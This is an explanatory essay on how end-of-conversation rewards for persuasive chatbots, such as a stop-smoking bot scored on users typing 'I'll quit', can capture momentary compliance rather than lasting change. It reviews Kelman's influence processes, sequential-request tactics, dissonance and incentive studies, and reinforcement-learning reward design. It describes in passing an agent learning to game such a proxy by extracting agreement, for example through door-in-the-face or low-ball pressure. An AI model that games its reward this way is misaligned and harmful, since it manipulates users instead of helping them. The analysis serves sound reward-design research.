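# Immediate Compliance and Durable Persuasion in the Rewards of Conversational Agents

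## Compliance, attitude change and rewards given at the end of a conversation

Some conversational agents are meant to change what people think or do, and developers often train them by scoring how each conversation turns out. For example, a stop-smoking chatbot might earn one point whenever the user types "I'll quit" before the chat closes. One user, Anna, types it because the chatbot has asked four times and she wants to get back to work. Another, Ben, types it because he worked out during the chat what cigarettes cost him in a year and decided he would rather have the money. The chatbot earns one point in both cases, so the score doesn't show that only Ben was persuaded.

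A score like this is called an end-of-dialogue reward because it depends only on what the user says, does or rates by the end of the conversation. Whether it makes sense to train on such a reward depends largely on how many of the people whose responses earned the points are like Ben. Psychologists were studying much the same problem with human persuaders decades before anyone trained a chatbot, and their terms are useful here.

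### Compliance, attitude, intention and behaviour

Compliance is doing or agreeing to what someone asks, whether or not one's own view has changed. This is close to standard usage. *Social Influence*, a review of the field by Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), defines compliance as acquiescence to a request, which may be implicit, as when a political advertisement praises a candidate without asking for a vote. The definition does not involve belief. Attitude change is a change in a person's own evaluation of something, and it can outlast the situation that produced it. An intention is what a person plans to do, and behaviour is what the person does.

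Anna and Ben both complied, but Ben's attitude also shifted and he formed an intention. Neither has had time to change their behaviour by smoking fewer cigarettes.

These four can be present or absent in almost any combination. A smoker on a hospital ward may go a week without a cigarette and still like smoking as much as ever, while another may come to loathe the habit but keep it for years. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, criticise most research on AI persuasion for treating persuasion as a single end-point, and they designed their own study to keep the parts separate. In four weekly chats, 770 Italian adults each talked with a language model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After every chat they reported how strong their original arguments still seemed, how much the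 conversation had altered their views, and how they would split 100 euros between themselves and a charity. The euros were hypothetical, so even this last measure recorded only what participants said they would give. Carrillo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) in which AI communicators were about as persuasive as human ones overall, but comparatively weaker at changing people's intentions than their attitudes.

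### Kelman's three processes

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman spent much of his career studying how deep and durable attitude changes are. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes an experiment from his doctoral research in which seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their own opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. One group was strongly encouraged to agree with the speaker and guaranteed an attractive reward for doing so, while another had much more freedom. The pupils under pressure agreed with the speaker most in their essays, which on their own would have suggested that the pressure worked. But separate questionnaires completed before and after showed the most attitude change in the freer group, even among pupils whose essays had disagreed with the speaker.

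Kelman soon found the contrast between public conformity and private acceptance too crude. Accounts of ideological conversion and "brainwashing" described people whose new beliefs were sincere but needed constant outside support. Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, therefore distinguished three processes of influence, and Kelman (1961), in *Processes of Opinion Change*, set out the conditions under which he expected each kind of change to show itself and to lapse.

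Kelman also used the word compliance, but in a narrower sense than the one above. He meant going along in order to get a favourable reaction, which could be a reward, an escape from punishment or just approval. He expected an opinion of this sort to appear only under surveillance, when the influencer can see it or will probably find out, and to disappear once it no longer brings that reaction. Anna's case fits this description.

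In identification, a person adopts an opinion because it is part of a relationship that helps define who they are, such as patient to doctor or member to group. They believe it even in private, but it comes up only when the relationship is relevant, and they drop it when it no longer serves that relationship. An example would be a smoker who quits because he has come to think of the chatbot as his coach.

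Ben's case is internalization, in which a person accepts an opinion because its content fits their values. An internalized opinion doesn't depend on an onlooker or a relationship, and it comes up whenever those values are relevant. Other considerations can still outweigh it on a given evening, such as when Ben is at a party, and he would give it up if he stopped seeing it as the best way to get what he values. Kelman did not equate internalization with good reasoning. One of his examples is an authoritarian who adopts racist attitudes because they fit an irrational view of the world. He also warned that pure cases are rare and that most real episodes mix the processes.

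In his experiment, Black college freshmen listened to one of four tape-recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as having power over rewards and punishments, as attractive to be associated with, as credible, or, in the control condition, as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires. For one, the speaker was on their minds and could see their answers. For another, he was on their minds but could not see their answers, and for the third, neither was true. When the speaker had power over rewards, the change in opinion depended on whether he could see the answers. When he was attractive, it depended on whether he was on the students' minds, and when he was credible, it depended on neither.

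The result is tidy, but two experiments with taped talks are modest evidence for such a well-known model. Kelman himself says he never pursued the systematic programme of experiments he had planned. He does report a later experiment, from 1960, in which a taped talk promoted a new approach to science teaching. One version tied the approach to the value of personal responsibility, and another tied it to groups the listeners admired. The first version produced attitudes that depended less on listeners having the speaker in mind and carried over more readily to other issues, which is consistent with the earlier result.

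Still, the design exposes a weakness in the stop-smoking chatbot's score. An end-of-dialogue reward is like using only Kelman's surveillance questionnaire and leaving out the other two. The user answers while the agent is recording the response and any relationship with it is most vivid, and all three kinds of change look alike under those conditions. Users may care about a program's approval, since Carrillo and colleagues draw on theory that people carry over social habits from human conversation when a system shows social cues such as politeness and empathy. Even if Anna didn't care about the chatbot's approval, she could have given the same answer just to end the chat.

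Kelman's conditions describe circumstances and don't quantify how well a change lasts. One measure of this is the persistence ratio, which is the effect remaining at a later time *t* divided by the immediate effect, with both measured against a control group that had no such conversation.

- Right after the chat, users rate their wish to quit at 62 out of 100 and the control group at 50, an effect of 12 points.
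- Eight weeks later the averages are 55 and 52, an effect of 3 points, so the persistence ratio is 3/12, or 0.25.

The control group is needed because people's wish to quit changes even without the conversation (every January, for instance), and that change would otherwise be mistaken for persistence or decay of the effect. A ratio above 1 means the effect grew, and a negative ratio means it reversed. The ratio doesn't measure the effect's size, so a tiny effect that lasts perfectly can have a higher ratio than a large one that loses half its strength, yet do less good. The ratio is also useless when the immediate effect is close to zero, and it requires the same measure at both times. Comparing "I'll quit" with cigarettes smoked in March instead measures follow-through, which is whether people do what they agreed to do.

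### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. A chatbot's policy is its rule for choosing what to say next given the conversation so far. An episode is one complete run from start to finish, which for a chatbot is usually one conversation. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on the subject, explains that every episode ends in a terminal state and that the next begins independently of how the last one ended. If Anna comes back in a month, still smoking, the usual set-up treats her return as a new episode and does not lower the reward for the earlier chat.

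The same chapter has a warning about choosing rewards. A developer who wants a program to win at chess should reward only winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them while losing the game. Similarly, a conversational agent rewarded when a user says "I'll quit" may learn to get people to say it without getting them to quit.

Developers seldom have a person on hand to score every one of the thousands of replies that training requires, so they often train a second model, a reward model, to predict the score. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions; collect people's preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to them; then have the language model generate answers, score them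 with the reward model, and adjust that model towards higher scores. Lambert calls such reward models proxies for the true objective. RLHF is now just one part of the training that follows a language model's initial pass over text. It is the part concerned with what people like, and it is used alongside imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

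Much of this training optimizes only for the next message. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes the single-turn version, in which the policy writes one reply to an existing conversation and the reward model scores that reply. Policies trained this way tend to serve the immediate turn at the expense of the conversation as a whole. Multi-turn methods address that problem by passing credit back from later turns to earlier ones, but they don't address the long term.

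Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, give the standard formulation for agents whose success becomes clear only after a whole conversation. Write *r* for the reward at each turn, *T* for the last turn that earns one, and γ (gamma) for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts. The return that the policy learns to maximise, counted from turn *t*, is

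G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r_T

Suppose that the stop-smoking chat has ten turns and the only reward is 1 point at the tenth. With γ at 0.9, the opening message gets credit of 0.9⁹, about 0.39. With γ at 0.99 it gets about 0.91, so the agent has more reason to lay groundwork early. If Anna lights a cigarette on the way home, the reward doesn't change, because the sum stops at *T* and raising γ only changes the weights on terms already in it. A developer who sets γ close to 1 can therefore call the agent "far-sighted" within the ten messages, but not about the following week.

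Published systems for training dialogue agents also count rewards only within a conversation. *UserRL* (2025) has an option that credits each turn with the discounted rewards of later turns in the same interaction. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains agents to pursue social goals in dialogue, sets a maximum number of turns. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) train an agent to solicit donations in ten-turn conversations. A second language model plays the donor, so there is no donor to follow up with a week later.

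A later outcome can affect the reward only if someone measures or predicts it and includes it. Jiang and colleagues' formulation allows this because the reward can be any function of the conversation, the agent's reply and whatever comes back next. However, their worked example ends the episode at the first sign of success, such as a purchase. Retraining slowly does not solve this by itself. Their method deploys an agent, logs its conversations for a period, possibly for weeks, and then trains on the batch. A purchase made on the first day is still rewarded as a purchase at the end of a chat, even if the customer has since returned the goods.

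### The signals that stand in for success

Developers and researchers commonly use five signals to measure success, and they can observe some earlier than others.

| Signal | When it becomes visible | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Stated agreement ("I'll quit", "I'll donate") | During the chat | Compliance, and perhaps an intention |
| Donation or purchase | During the chat or soon after it | One act |
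| Change in survey answers | Just after the chat, against answers from before it | Attitude, as the person reports it |
| Thumbs-up or other rating | After a reply, or as the chat closes | Approval of the reply or the conversation |
| Continued use | From the next message to weeks later | Behaviour towards the agent |

Studies often combine several measures of persuasion in one reward. Zeng and colleagues add a score for agreeing to donate to a score for the amount, then subtract a penalty for changing one's mind. The penalty is justified because many people who promised a donation in the human conversations behind their work gave nothing. A pledge can look as successful as a payment in a log, even though only the payment is behaviour.

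Survey answers come closer to measuring attitudes, although people usually give them right after the conversation. People, like programs, respond to rewards based on such immediate results. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports an experiment in which human persuaders had at most ten messages to win over a partner. The persuaders earned a dollar for every twenty percentage points by which the partner's support for a proposition moved in the assigned direction, up to five dollars. The instructions included no extra payment for lasting change.

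Some developers score replies without any input from the user. *PersuaRL* (2026), a system for selling insurance, includes in its reward another language model's score for how persuasive and engaging each reply is. That score is available as soon as the reply is written, before the customer has reacted.

Continued use is the only signal in the table that can arrive over weeks, but it measures whether people come back to the agent, which may not reflect lasting change. Someone who has stopped smoking may have no further reason to open a stop-smoking app, while someone who relapses every fortnight has good reason to keep opening it.

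## Request tactics that raise agreement, and how often people follow through

Stated agreement is probably the easiest of these signals to raise, since fundraisers and salespeople have long known how to do it. They make another request before the one they care about, or change the terms after the other person has agreed. Psychologists have tested such tactics since the 1960s, usually by having a stranger ask for something in a short conversation at the door or on the phone, then counting how many people say yes.

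Some researchers counted both the people who agreed to a request, usually called verbal compliance, and the people who then did what they had agreed to, called behavioural compliance. Suppose a blood service asks 100 students outright to give blood tomorrow, and 30 agree and 15 turn up. It then tries a tactic on another 100 students, and 50 agree. If 25 of them turn up, the tactic has brought in ten extra donors, and half of those who agreed have followed through, as before. If only 15 turn up, the tactic has produced 20 extra promises but no extra donors. A reward for agreement would be the same in both cases.

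### Foot-in-the-door

A requester using the foot-in-the-door technique first asks for a small favour that nearly everyone grants, then for the larger one they wanted all along. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the founding experiments in 1966, both with Californian householders. In one, a caller asked women a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later the caller asked to send five or six men round for two hours to list the household products in their cupboards. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had not been called before. Among women who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked them, 33% accepted the visit, which suggests that doing the small favour mattered more than agreeing to it.

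In the other, better-known experiment, a visitor asked residents to display a small sign about safe driving, and about two weeks later a different person asked to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Of these residents, 76% agreed, compared with 17% of residents who had received no earlier visit. In both experiments, Freedman and Fraser recorded only whether people agreed, not whether they followed through.

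The usual explanation is self-perception, the idea that people learn what they are like partly by noticing what they do. A resident who has put up a small sign starts to see herself as someone who helps good causes and acts accordingly when the next request comes. Isenberg and Brauer (2014) explain both this technique and the low-ball, described below, through commitment. They argue that people who have committed themselves are more likely to follow through because they want to stay consistent with their self-image and past behaviour. Either explanation would allow the effect to last for some days and carry over to a different requester, as it did with the lawn signs.

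*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis of foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face, found that foot-in-the-door worked equally well whatever the delay between requests. It worked better when the first request came without an incentive, which fits self-perception theory, since people learn little about their own character from a favour they did for a reward. The theory also predicts a stronger effect when the first favour takes more effort, but the meta-analysis found no such pattern. Dolinski (2009) considers his own results a serious challenge to the self-perception account. Gamian-Wilk defends it in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique* and suggests that there are two foot-in-the-door strategies with separate mechanisms.

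The effect is also much smaller than the lawn-sign experiment suggests. The 1984 meta-analysis found a correlation of r = .17 between receiving the tactic and complying, even under the best conditions. If about half of all the people asked agree, the tactic raises agreement by roughly 17 percentage points, compared with 59 in the lawn-sign experiment. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes an attempt to repeat the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the procedure worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

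Few early researchers checked whether people did the larger favour. Foss and Dempsey (1979), in *Blood Donation and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, could name only two studies that had. In one, Pliner and colleagues nearly doubled the number of people giving to a cancer charity in a Toronto suburb. But small donations are easy to get, and 48% of people gave even without a smaller request first. In the other, Cialdini and Ascani (1976) failed to increase blood donation with the technique. They made the second request straight after the first, so perhaps the students' view of themselves had no time to change.

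Foss and Dempsey tested whether making a small request first would lead more people to give blood. At a small rural university, volunteers asked students in dormitories to put a Red Cross poster on their doors, then asked them to give blood either immediately, three days later or five days later. Of the students who had received the poster request, 54% agreed to donate, compared with 53% of a control group who had received no earlier request. According to the Red Cross's attendance list, 26% of each group came to the donation centre. The delay made no significant difference.

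A larger first request didn't help either. In a second experiment, by phone at an urban university, some students first agreed to recruit four friends as donors. Across the groups that had received a first request, 26% agreed to give blood, compared with 20% of the control group, and only four of the 135 students donated. In a third experiment, face to face again, 20% of the students who had received both requests turned up, compared with 6% of the control group, but most of the difference came from the poster group, which happened to contain the most previous donors. Foss and Dempsey concluded that giving blood demands too much of people for a slight change in self-image to affect whether they do it. They acknowledge that, with only about 31 people per group, they could have missed a small effect.

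People who agreed to give blood were also more likely to follow through if they had donated before. In the first experiment, 14 of the 17 previous donors who agreed gave blood, compared with only 4 of the 19 who agreed but had never donated.

### Door-in-the-face

In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester first asks for something so large that almost everyone refuses, then asks for the smaller favour they wanted all along. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this on 72 students at Arizona State University. Of the students asked only to chaperone some juvenile offenders at the zoo for two hours, 17% agreed. The researchers first asked others to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years. After refusing, 50% of these students agreed to the zoo trip.

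This is one of the older findings in social psychology that has replicated well. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure in Germany and found similar rates of agreement. They approached 410 people on the Cologne campus, well over five times the original sample, according to Genschow's article for SPSP, *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?* Some of these people heard another small request before the zoo trip instead of an extreme one. They agreed to the trip less often than people who had turned down the extreme request, so hearing two requests is not enough to produce the effect.

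Cialdini's explanation is reciprocity. The requester has made a concession, so the other person feels obliged to make one in return, and can only do so by saying yes. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976), in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, pointed out that the retreat also makes the favour less demanding, and designed an experiment to separate this effect from reciprocity. They phoned students about unpaid work in a mental health programme. One group first heard a request for two hours a week over two years, then a request for two hours once. Two other groups heard about two jobs of equal length. The caller told one of these groups that the second job would benefit him less, which was a concession but made the job no easier for the student. He told the other group that the second job would be easier for them, without giving anything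 up himself.

The standard version won agreement from 76.5% of students, and the offer of an easier job did about as well, at 78.9%. The caller's sacrifice won only 40%, not significantly above the 28.6% who agreed to a single plain request. Miller and colleagues concluded that the second request works because it looks small beside the first, but they also noted evidence against a simple contrast effect. Students who heard both requests together and could choose between them were no more willing than a control group, and the tactic failed when a different person made the second request. Genschow and colleagues still take their replication as support for reciprocity, and the question looks open.

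On either account, the second request has to come soon after the first, and the 1984 meta-analysis found that the tactic worked only when the delay between requests was brief. But the resulting agreement lasted beyond the call in Miller's experiment. The callers asked everyone who agreed to make an appointment with the programme's coordinator. In the door-in-the-face group, 11 of 13 kept it, compared with 3 of 6 in the control group. As a share of everyone called, that is 65% against 14%.

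Larger collections of studies are less encouraging. In 2012 Thomas Feeley, Ashley Anker and Ariel Aloe pooled the first 35 years of experiments on the door-in-the-face technique and found an effect of r = .126 on verbal compliance, from 78 comparisons. The effect on behaviour, from 39 comparisons, was r = .052 and not statistically significant. According to the University at Buffalo's press release for the study, *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012), the technique may get people to agree to a donation but doesn't get them to follow through.

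That reading was too strong, because a non-significant result doesn't establish that there is no effect. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) updates the analysis with more data, covering 89 verbal comparisons and 53 behavioural ones. Both effects are now significant, at r = .14 for verbal compliance and r = .08 for behavioural compliance. The behavioural effects have grown over the years, while the verbal ones show no trend.

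The remaining gap between .14 and .08 could arise even if people break door-in-the-face promises no more often than ordinary ones. In the blood-service example, where half of those who agreed turned up with or without the tactic, r is about .20 for saying yes and .125 for turning up. It falls because some people agree and then stay at home, which shrinks the difference between the groups even when the same proportion of those who agreed stay at home in each. The drop in the 2025 review is about that size. This is only a rough check, because the verbal and behavioural figures come from partly different sets of studies, but the averages are compatible with ordinary rates of follow-through.

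The door-in-the-face tactic can also do worse than a plain request. UT Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) reports three experiments with 710 participants. After refusing an extreme favour, people inclined to think abstractly were less likely than concrete thinkers to agree to a small one. When the researchers asked only for the small favour, a high percentage of both groups agreed. Erin Burgoon, one of the researchers, therefore called the technique riskier than asking outright.

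### Low-ball

In the low-ball technique, the requester asks for only one favour, gets agreement on attractive terms, and then reveals worse ones. For instance, a car salesman might settle on a price with a buyer and then claim to have discovered that the car costs $500 more.

In 1978, Cialdini and colleagues tested the low-ball technique by inviting students to take part in a psychology experiment that began at seven in the morning. When the caller mentioned the time at the outset, 31% agreed. When the caller used the low-ball, mentioning the time only after the student had said yes and then asking again, 56% agreed. Of all the students in the low-ball group, 53% showed up, compared with 24% of all those in the other group. In the low-ball group, 18 of the 19 students who had accepted the early start showed up.

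Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, combined this result with 18 others and found compliance of 53.7% with the tactic and 32.6% without it. They added up the participants across studies, which ignores differences between settings. They also searched only for published articles, which leaves out unpublished failed experiments, so the true effect may be smaller.

The tactic also depends on keeping the price increase modest. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev asked people to give two dollars to the American Cancer Society. When they requested it all at once, 26% agreed. When they asked for $1.50 and then another 50 cents, 41% agreed, but when they started at 50 cents and added $1.50, only 11% did. Burger and Caputo suggest that a steep increase may provoke reactance, the motive to resist when one's freedom seems under threat, or may look unreasonable compared with the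 first price. They didn't find a study that tested either idea directly.

Cialdini's group thought that the first yes commits people to the action itself, so they stick with it when the price rises. Burger and Petty (1981) found that the effect shrank or disappeared when a different person made the second request, which commitment to the action alone wouldn't explain. They argued that people feel they owe something to the person they agreed to help. As a third explanation, Burger and Caputo suggest that people don't want to look cheap or insincere in front of someone who has just heard them agree. In two experiments, participants were less likely to accept the higher price if the requester interrupted them before they could answer aloud. Burger and Caputo acknowledge that this result fits all three explanations.

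### "But you are free to refuse"

The simplest of these tactics adds a few words to a single request, telling people they are free to accept or refuse. Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual introduced it in 2000 by asking strangers in a French shopping centre for money for the bus. The share who gave money was 10% without those words and 47.5% with them. The usual explanation is that people resist a request less when it doesn't seem to threaten their freedom.

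Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis covered 42 studies and over 22,000 people, and PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know* summarised it as showing that the technique doubles the chance that someone will say yes. A newer, pre-registered meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, drew on 52 experiments and found an average effect of g = 0.44, a little under half a standard deviation. By a standard conversion, that would raise a 10% rate of agreement to about 20%, but a 30% rate only to about 49%, so agreement would roughly double only where few people would have agreed anyway. Only seven of the studies had a low risk of bias. The effect was also stronger face to face than in other settings, so a chatbot might not get the same result by typing the phrase.

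People who agree to give someone bus fare usually hand it over while the requester is still standing there. The original experiment therefore recorded real behaviour, but it can't show whether the phrase makes people more likely to keep a promise the following week.

### Do some agreements hold better than others?

The experiments that counted both agreements and actions only partly support the expectation that people will follow through on foot-in-the-door and low-ball agreements, which rest on a commitment, but not on door-in-the-face agreements, which rest on a concession made in the moment. The percentages below are shares of everyone asked, with or without the tactic.

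| Experiment | Said yes (tactic / plain request) | Did it (tactic / plain request) |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door: Foss and Dempsey, first experiment | 54% / 53% | 26% / 26% |
| Foot-in-the-door: Foss and Dempsey, third experiment | 40% / 31% | 20% / 6% |
| Door-in-the-face: Miller and colleagues | 76% / 29% | 65% / 14% |
| Low-ball: Cialdini and colleagues (1978) | 56% / 31% | 53% / 24% |

The commitment account predicts the low-ball result, but not that door-in-the-face does as well or better. Foot-in-the-door gives no convincing advantage once the previous donors in the third experiment are considered. The experiments are small, and keeping an appointment is much easier than giving blood, so the tactics can't be ranked from this table. Miller's result is also far larger than the average in the 2025 review. Still, these results don't suggest that people are especially likely to break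 promises made after a door-in-the-face request.

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up two delays. Door-in-the-face needs a short delay between the first request and the second, but we can't infer from this how long a person will stand by their answer. A student who has agreed to meet a coordinator on Thursday has made a promise, whatever prompted it, and may keep it for the same reasons people keep other promises.

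There is some evidence that how a requester secures a promise affects whether people keep it. *Counting on Blood Donors* (Lipsitz, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 1989) compared two reminder calls to college students before a blood drive. One gave the time and place and told them to eat beforehand. The other also had them agree to be "counted on", and significantly more of those students attended. The students had already been recruited, so the extra step increased follow-through rather than initial agreement.

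The commitment a low-ball creates also transfers less easily than the word "commitment" suggests. If it weakens when a new person takes over the request, then some of it depends on the relationship with the first requester, and Kelman would have expected that influence to end once the relationship stopped mattering. There is a better case that foot-in-the-door has an effect that lasts from one occasion to another, since it has worked after two weeks and with a new requester. But the effect seems weak, perhaps too weak to get people to do anything they really mind doing.

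A chatbot meets the conditions for door-in-the-face and low-ball without trying, because the same agent makes every request within a few minutes.

### Attitudes and behaviour weeks later

The explanations above all involve people's thoughts and feelings, such as a new self-image, a debt to the requester or a wish not to look cheap. But most of the evidence only counts who agreed under which conditions. Burger and Caputo note that most low-ball studies took place in the field, with people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The behaviour is therefore realistic, but it is hard to ask participants what they were thinking. Studies in this literature rarely ask, though the researchers who requested a zoo trip or a pint of blood from students could also have asked whether they now thought more highly of volunteering or felt tricked.

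The follow-up periods are also short. Freedman and Fraser waited two weeks before making the large request, but measured nothing after people answered it. Foss and Dempsey's students had a day or two to keep their promise to give blood. The researchers would have counted one donation whether a student went on to donate regularly or never gave blood again.

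## Pressure, payment and guilt: agreement that fades or reverses

A year before the lawn-sign study, Jonathan Freedman published an experiment that did measure behavior weeks later. In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), an experimenter showed each schoolboy some toys, including a battery-powered robot that was far better than the rest, told him not to play with the robot and left the room. Some boys heard only that playing with it was wrong. Others also heard that the experimenter would be very angry and would have to do something about it.

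According to *Influence*, Robert Cialdini's popular book on persuasion, both warnings worked, and only one of the 22 boys in each group touched the robot. About six weeks later, a woman gave the boys a drawing test at the school and let them play with anything in the room while she marked it. This time 77% of the boys who had heard the severe threat played with the robot, compared with 33% of those who had heard the mild one.

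The experimenter stayed in the room with some other boys during the first session, so they had no real chance to disobey. The severity of the threat made little difference to what these boys did later. The effect of the mild warning therefore seems to have lasted in the boys left alone because they had resisted the robot by themselves.

On the first day, the mild and severe threats would each have scored 21 out of 22. Testing 2,000 boys that afternoon would only have shown more precisely that the two worked equally well. Training a program on first-day obedience would not have favored the mild threat, and might have favored the severe one. When Biaggio and Rodrigues ran a similar experiment in Rio de Janeiro in 1971, 80% of children who were unlikely to be caught obeyed a severe threat, but only 45% obeyed a mild one.

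### Insufficient justification

The usual explanation is that a boy who obeys a severe threat knows why he did it, and his reason disappears along with the threat. A boy who heard only a mild warning can't explain his obedience as easily, so he may decide that the robot wasn't so great, or that he isn't someone who breaks rules. Psychologists call this insufficient justification.

Some direct evidence suggests that children's opinions of the toy change. BCcampus' *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, a textbook chapter, describes an earlier experiment in which young children rated a forbidden toy lower after a mild threat than they had at the start. Children who received a harsh threat rated it higher than the mildly threatened children did. The chapter cites Freedman to show that these changes lasted for weeks, but Freedman tested different, older children, and his main evidence was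 what they played with.

The idea comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when two things they know don't fit together, and may change one of them to relieve the discomfort. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, applied it to people who say something they don't believe. Let D be the total weight of whatever clashes with having said it, and C the total weight of whatever justifies having said it, such as pay or pressure. The amount of dissonance then depends on

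D / (D + C)

If D is 4 and a small payment makes C equal to 1, the fraction is 0.8. A large payment that makes C equal to 12 lowers it to 0.25. On this theory, people should change their minds most when the payment is just enough to get them to make the statement.

Kelman's comic-book experiment had produced similar evidence, but Festinger and Carlsmith considered it inconclusive. More pupils had complied when the reward was larger, so those who complied for a large reward may have differed from those who complied for a small one, and a fair test needed nearly everyone to comply.

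Male Stanford students spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then claimed that an assistant hadn't turned up, and offered some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in asked them how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The students thought the interview was part of an unrelated survey, so they had little reason to keep up the lie.

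Students in the control group, who had not been asked to lie, rated the tasks −0.45 on average. The $20 group's average was −0.05, which wasn't significantly different, and the $1 group's was +1.35, significantly higher than either. Both paid groups had told the same lie, but only the $1 payment seemed to change what students thought of the tasks.

Each group had only 20 students after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11 others, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some of the 11 had guessed the purpose of the payment, and two had told the next participant the truth. The interview came within minutes of the lie, so the experiment can't show whether the new opinion lasted.

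FORRT's open textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance* describes how several early dissonance researchers came to see choice as necessary for the effect. In *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude in attitude change* (1967), Linder, Cooper and Jones found that low pay changed attitudes more than high pay only when people could still refuse after learning the amount. When people learned the amount after committing themselves, higher pay produced more change.

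A much larger test has since cast doubt on the importance of choice. In 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues reported an experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, some of whom wrote an essay against their own views. The experimenters told half of these essay writers that they were free to decline. The theory predicts more attitude change in that half, but there was no significant difference between the two groups. Both ended up closer to the essay's position than people who had written about a neutral topic.

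Arguing for a position can therefore still move people towards it, but perhaps not because of dissonance. People may convince themselves by thinking up arguments, an explanation Festinger and Carlsmith knew of and thought incomplete. Freedman's result doesn't depend on which theory is right, but it comes from a few dozen boys. It supports the claim that groups that obey equally at first can behave differently later more strongly than the claim that the effects of mild pressure generally last longer.

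### Paying people to do things

Rewarding people for something they already enjoy can make them less interested in it. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate for drawing and gave it to them afterwards. A week or two later, these children spent 8.6% of their free play time drawing, compared with 16.7% for children who had received no reward. Children who had received the same certificate as a surprise spent 18.1%, so the drop in interest seems to have come from drawing in order to get the reward.

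Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments of this kind in 1999. When people expected a reward for doing a task, finishing it or doing it well, they later chose to spend less time on it, by an average of 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations. Praise tended to increase that time, at least among college students. Rewards didn't have this harmful effect on dull tasks, where people had little interest to lose.

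That exception matters for an agent trying to get people to exercise or stop smoking, since many of its users won't enjoy the activity at first. Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy (2009) paid some American students $25 to visit a gym once in a week. They paid others a further $100 to go eight more times over the next four weeks. After the payments stopped, the students who had earned the extra $100 went more often than both the control group and those paid for only one visit. The gain came entirely from people who hadn't been regular gym-goers. In a similar later study, Dan Acland and Matthew Levy also found that attendance stayed higher after the payments ended, but much of the increase disappeared over the winter break.

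Paying people to quit smoking had a similar result. Kevin Volpp and colleagues (2009) offered some employees of a large American company up to $750 for completing a stop-smoking programme and staying off cigarettes, and checked their claims with biochemical tests. Nine or twelve months after enrolment, 14.7% of those offered money had quit, compared with 5.0% of those who received only information. Six months later, after the payments had ended, the rates were 9.4% and 3.6%. The difference had shrunk from 9.7 percentage points to 5.8, a persistence ratio of about 0.6.

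The effects of these payments lasted longer than insufficient justification would suggest, but Festinger and Carlsmith paid for only one statement, while Charness and Gneezy paid for a series of gym visits and Volpp and colleagues paid for months without smoking, long enough for people to get used to the new routine. Paying for a single gym visit wasn't enough to create a habit, and there is even less reason to expect that paying someone to promise a habit would be.

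### Reactance and confrontation

Influence can fail to last in several ways. It can fade, as in the earlier stop-smoking example, where the chat's effect on users' wish to quit fell from 12 points to 3 over eight weeks. Users can also fail to follow through, saying "I'll quit" but smoking as much as ever, whether or not their wish to quit has changed. If users' average wish to quit had instead dropped to 46, below the control group's 52, the chat would have backfired, because they would have been more inclined to quit without it.

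The certificate backfired, since the children who drew for it later drew less than children who had received nothing. The effect of Freedman's severe threat seems to have faded rather than reversed. But he compared two threats with each other, so we can't rule out that the severe one also made the robot more tempting.

The best-known explanation for backfire is reactance, the motive to resist a threat to one's freedom, which Jack Brehm described in 1966. People may do the forbidden thing, want it more, or come to dislike the person who forbade it. A smoker who was half inclined to quit might light up after being told he must stop, to show that the decision is still his.

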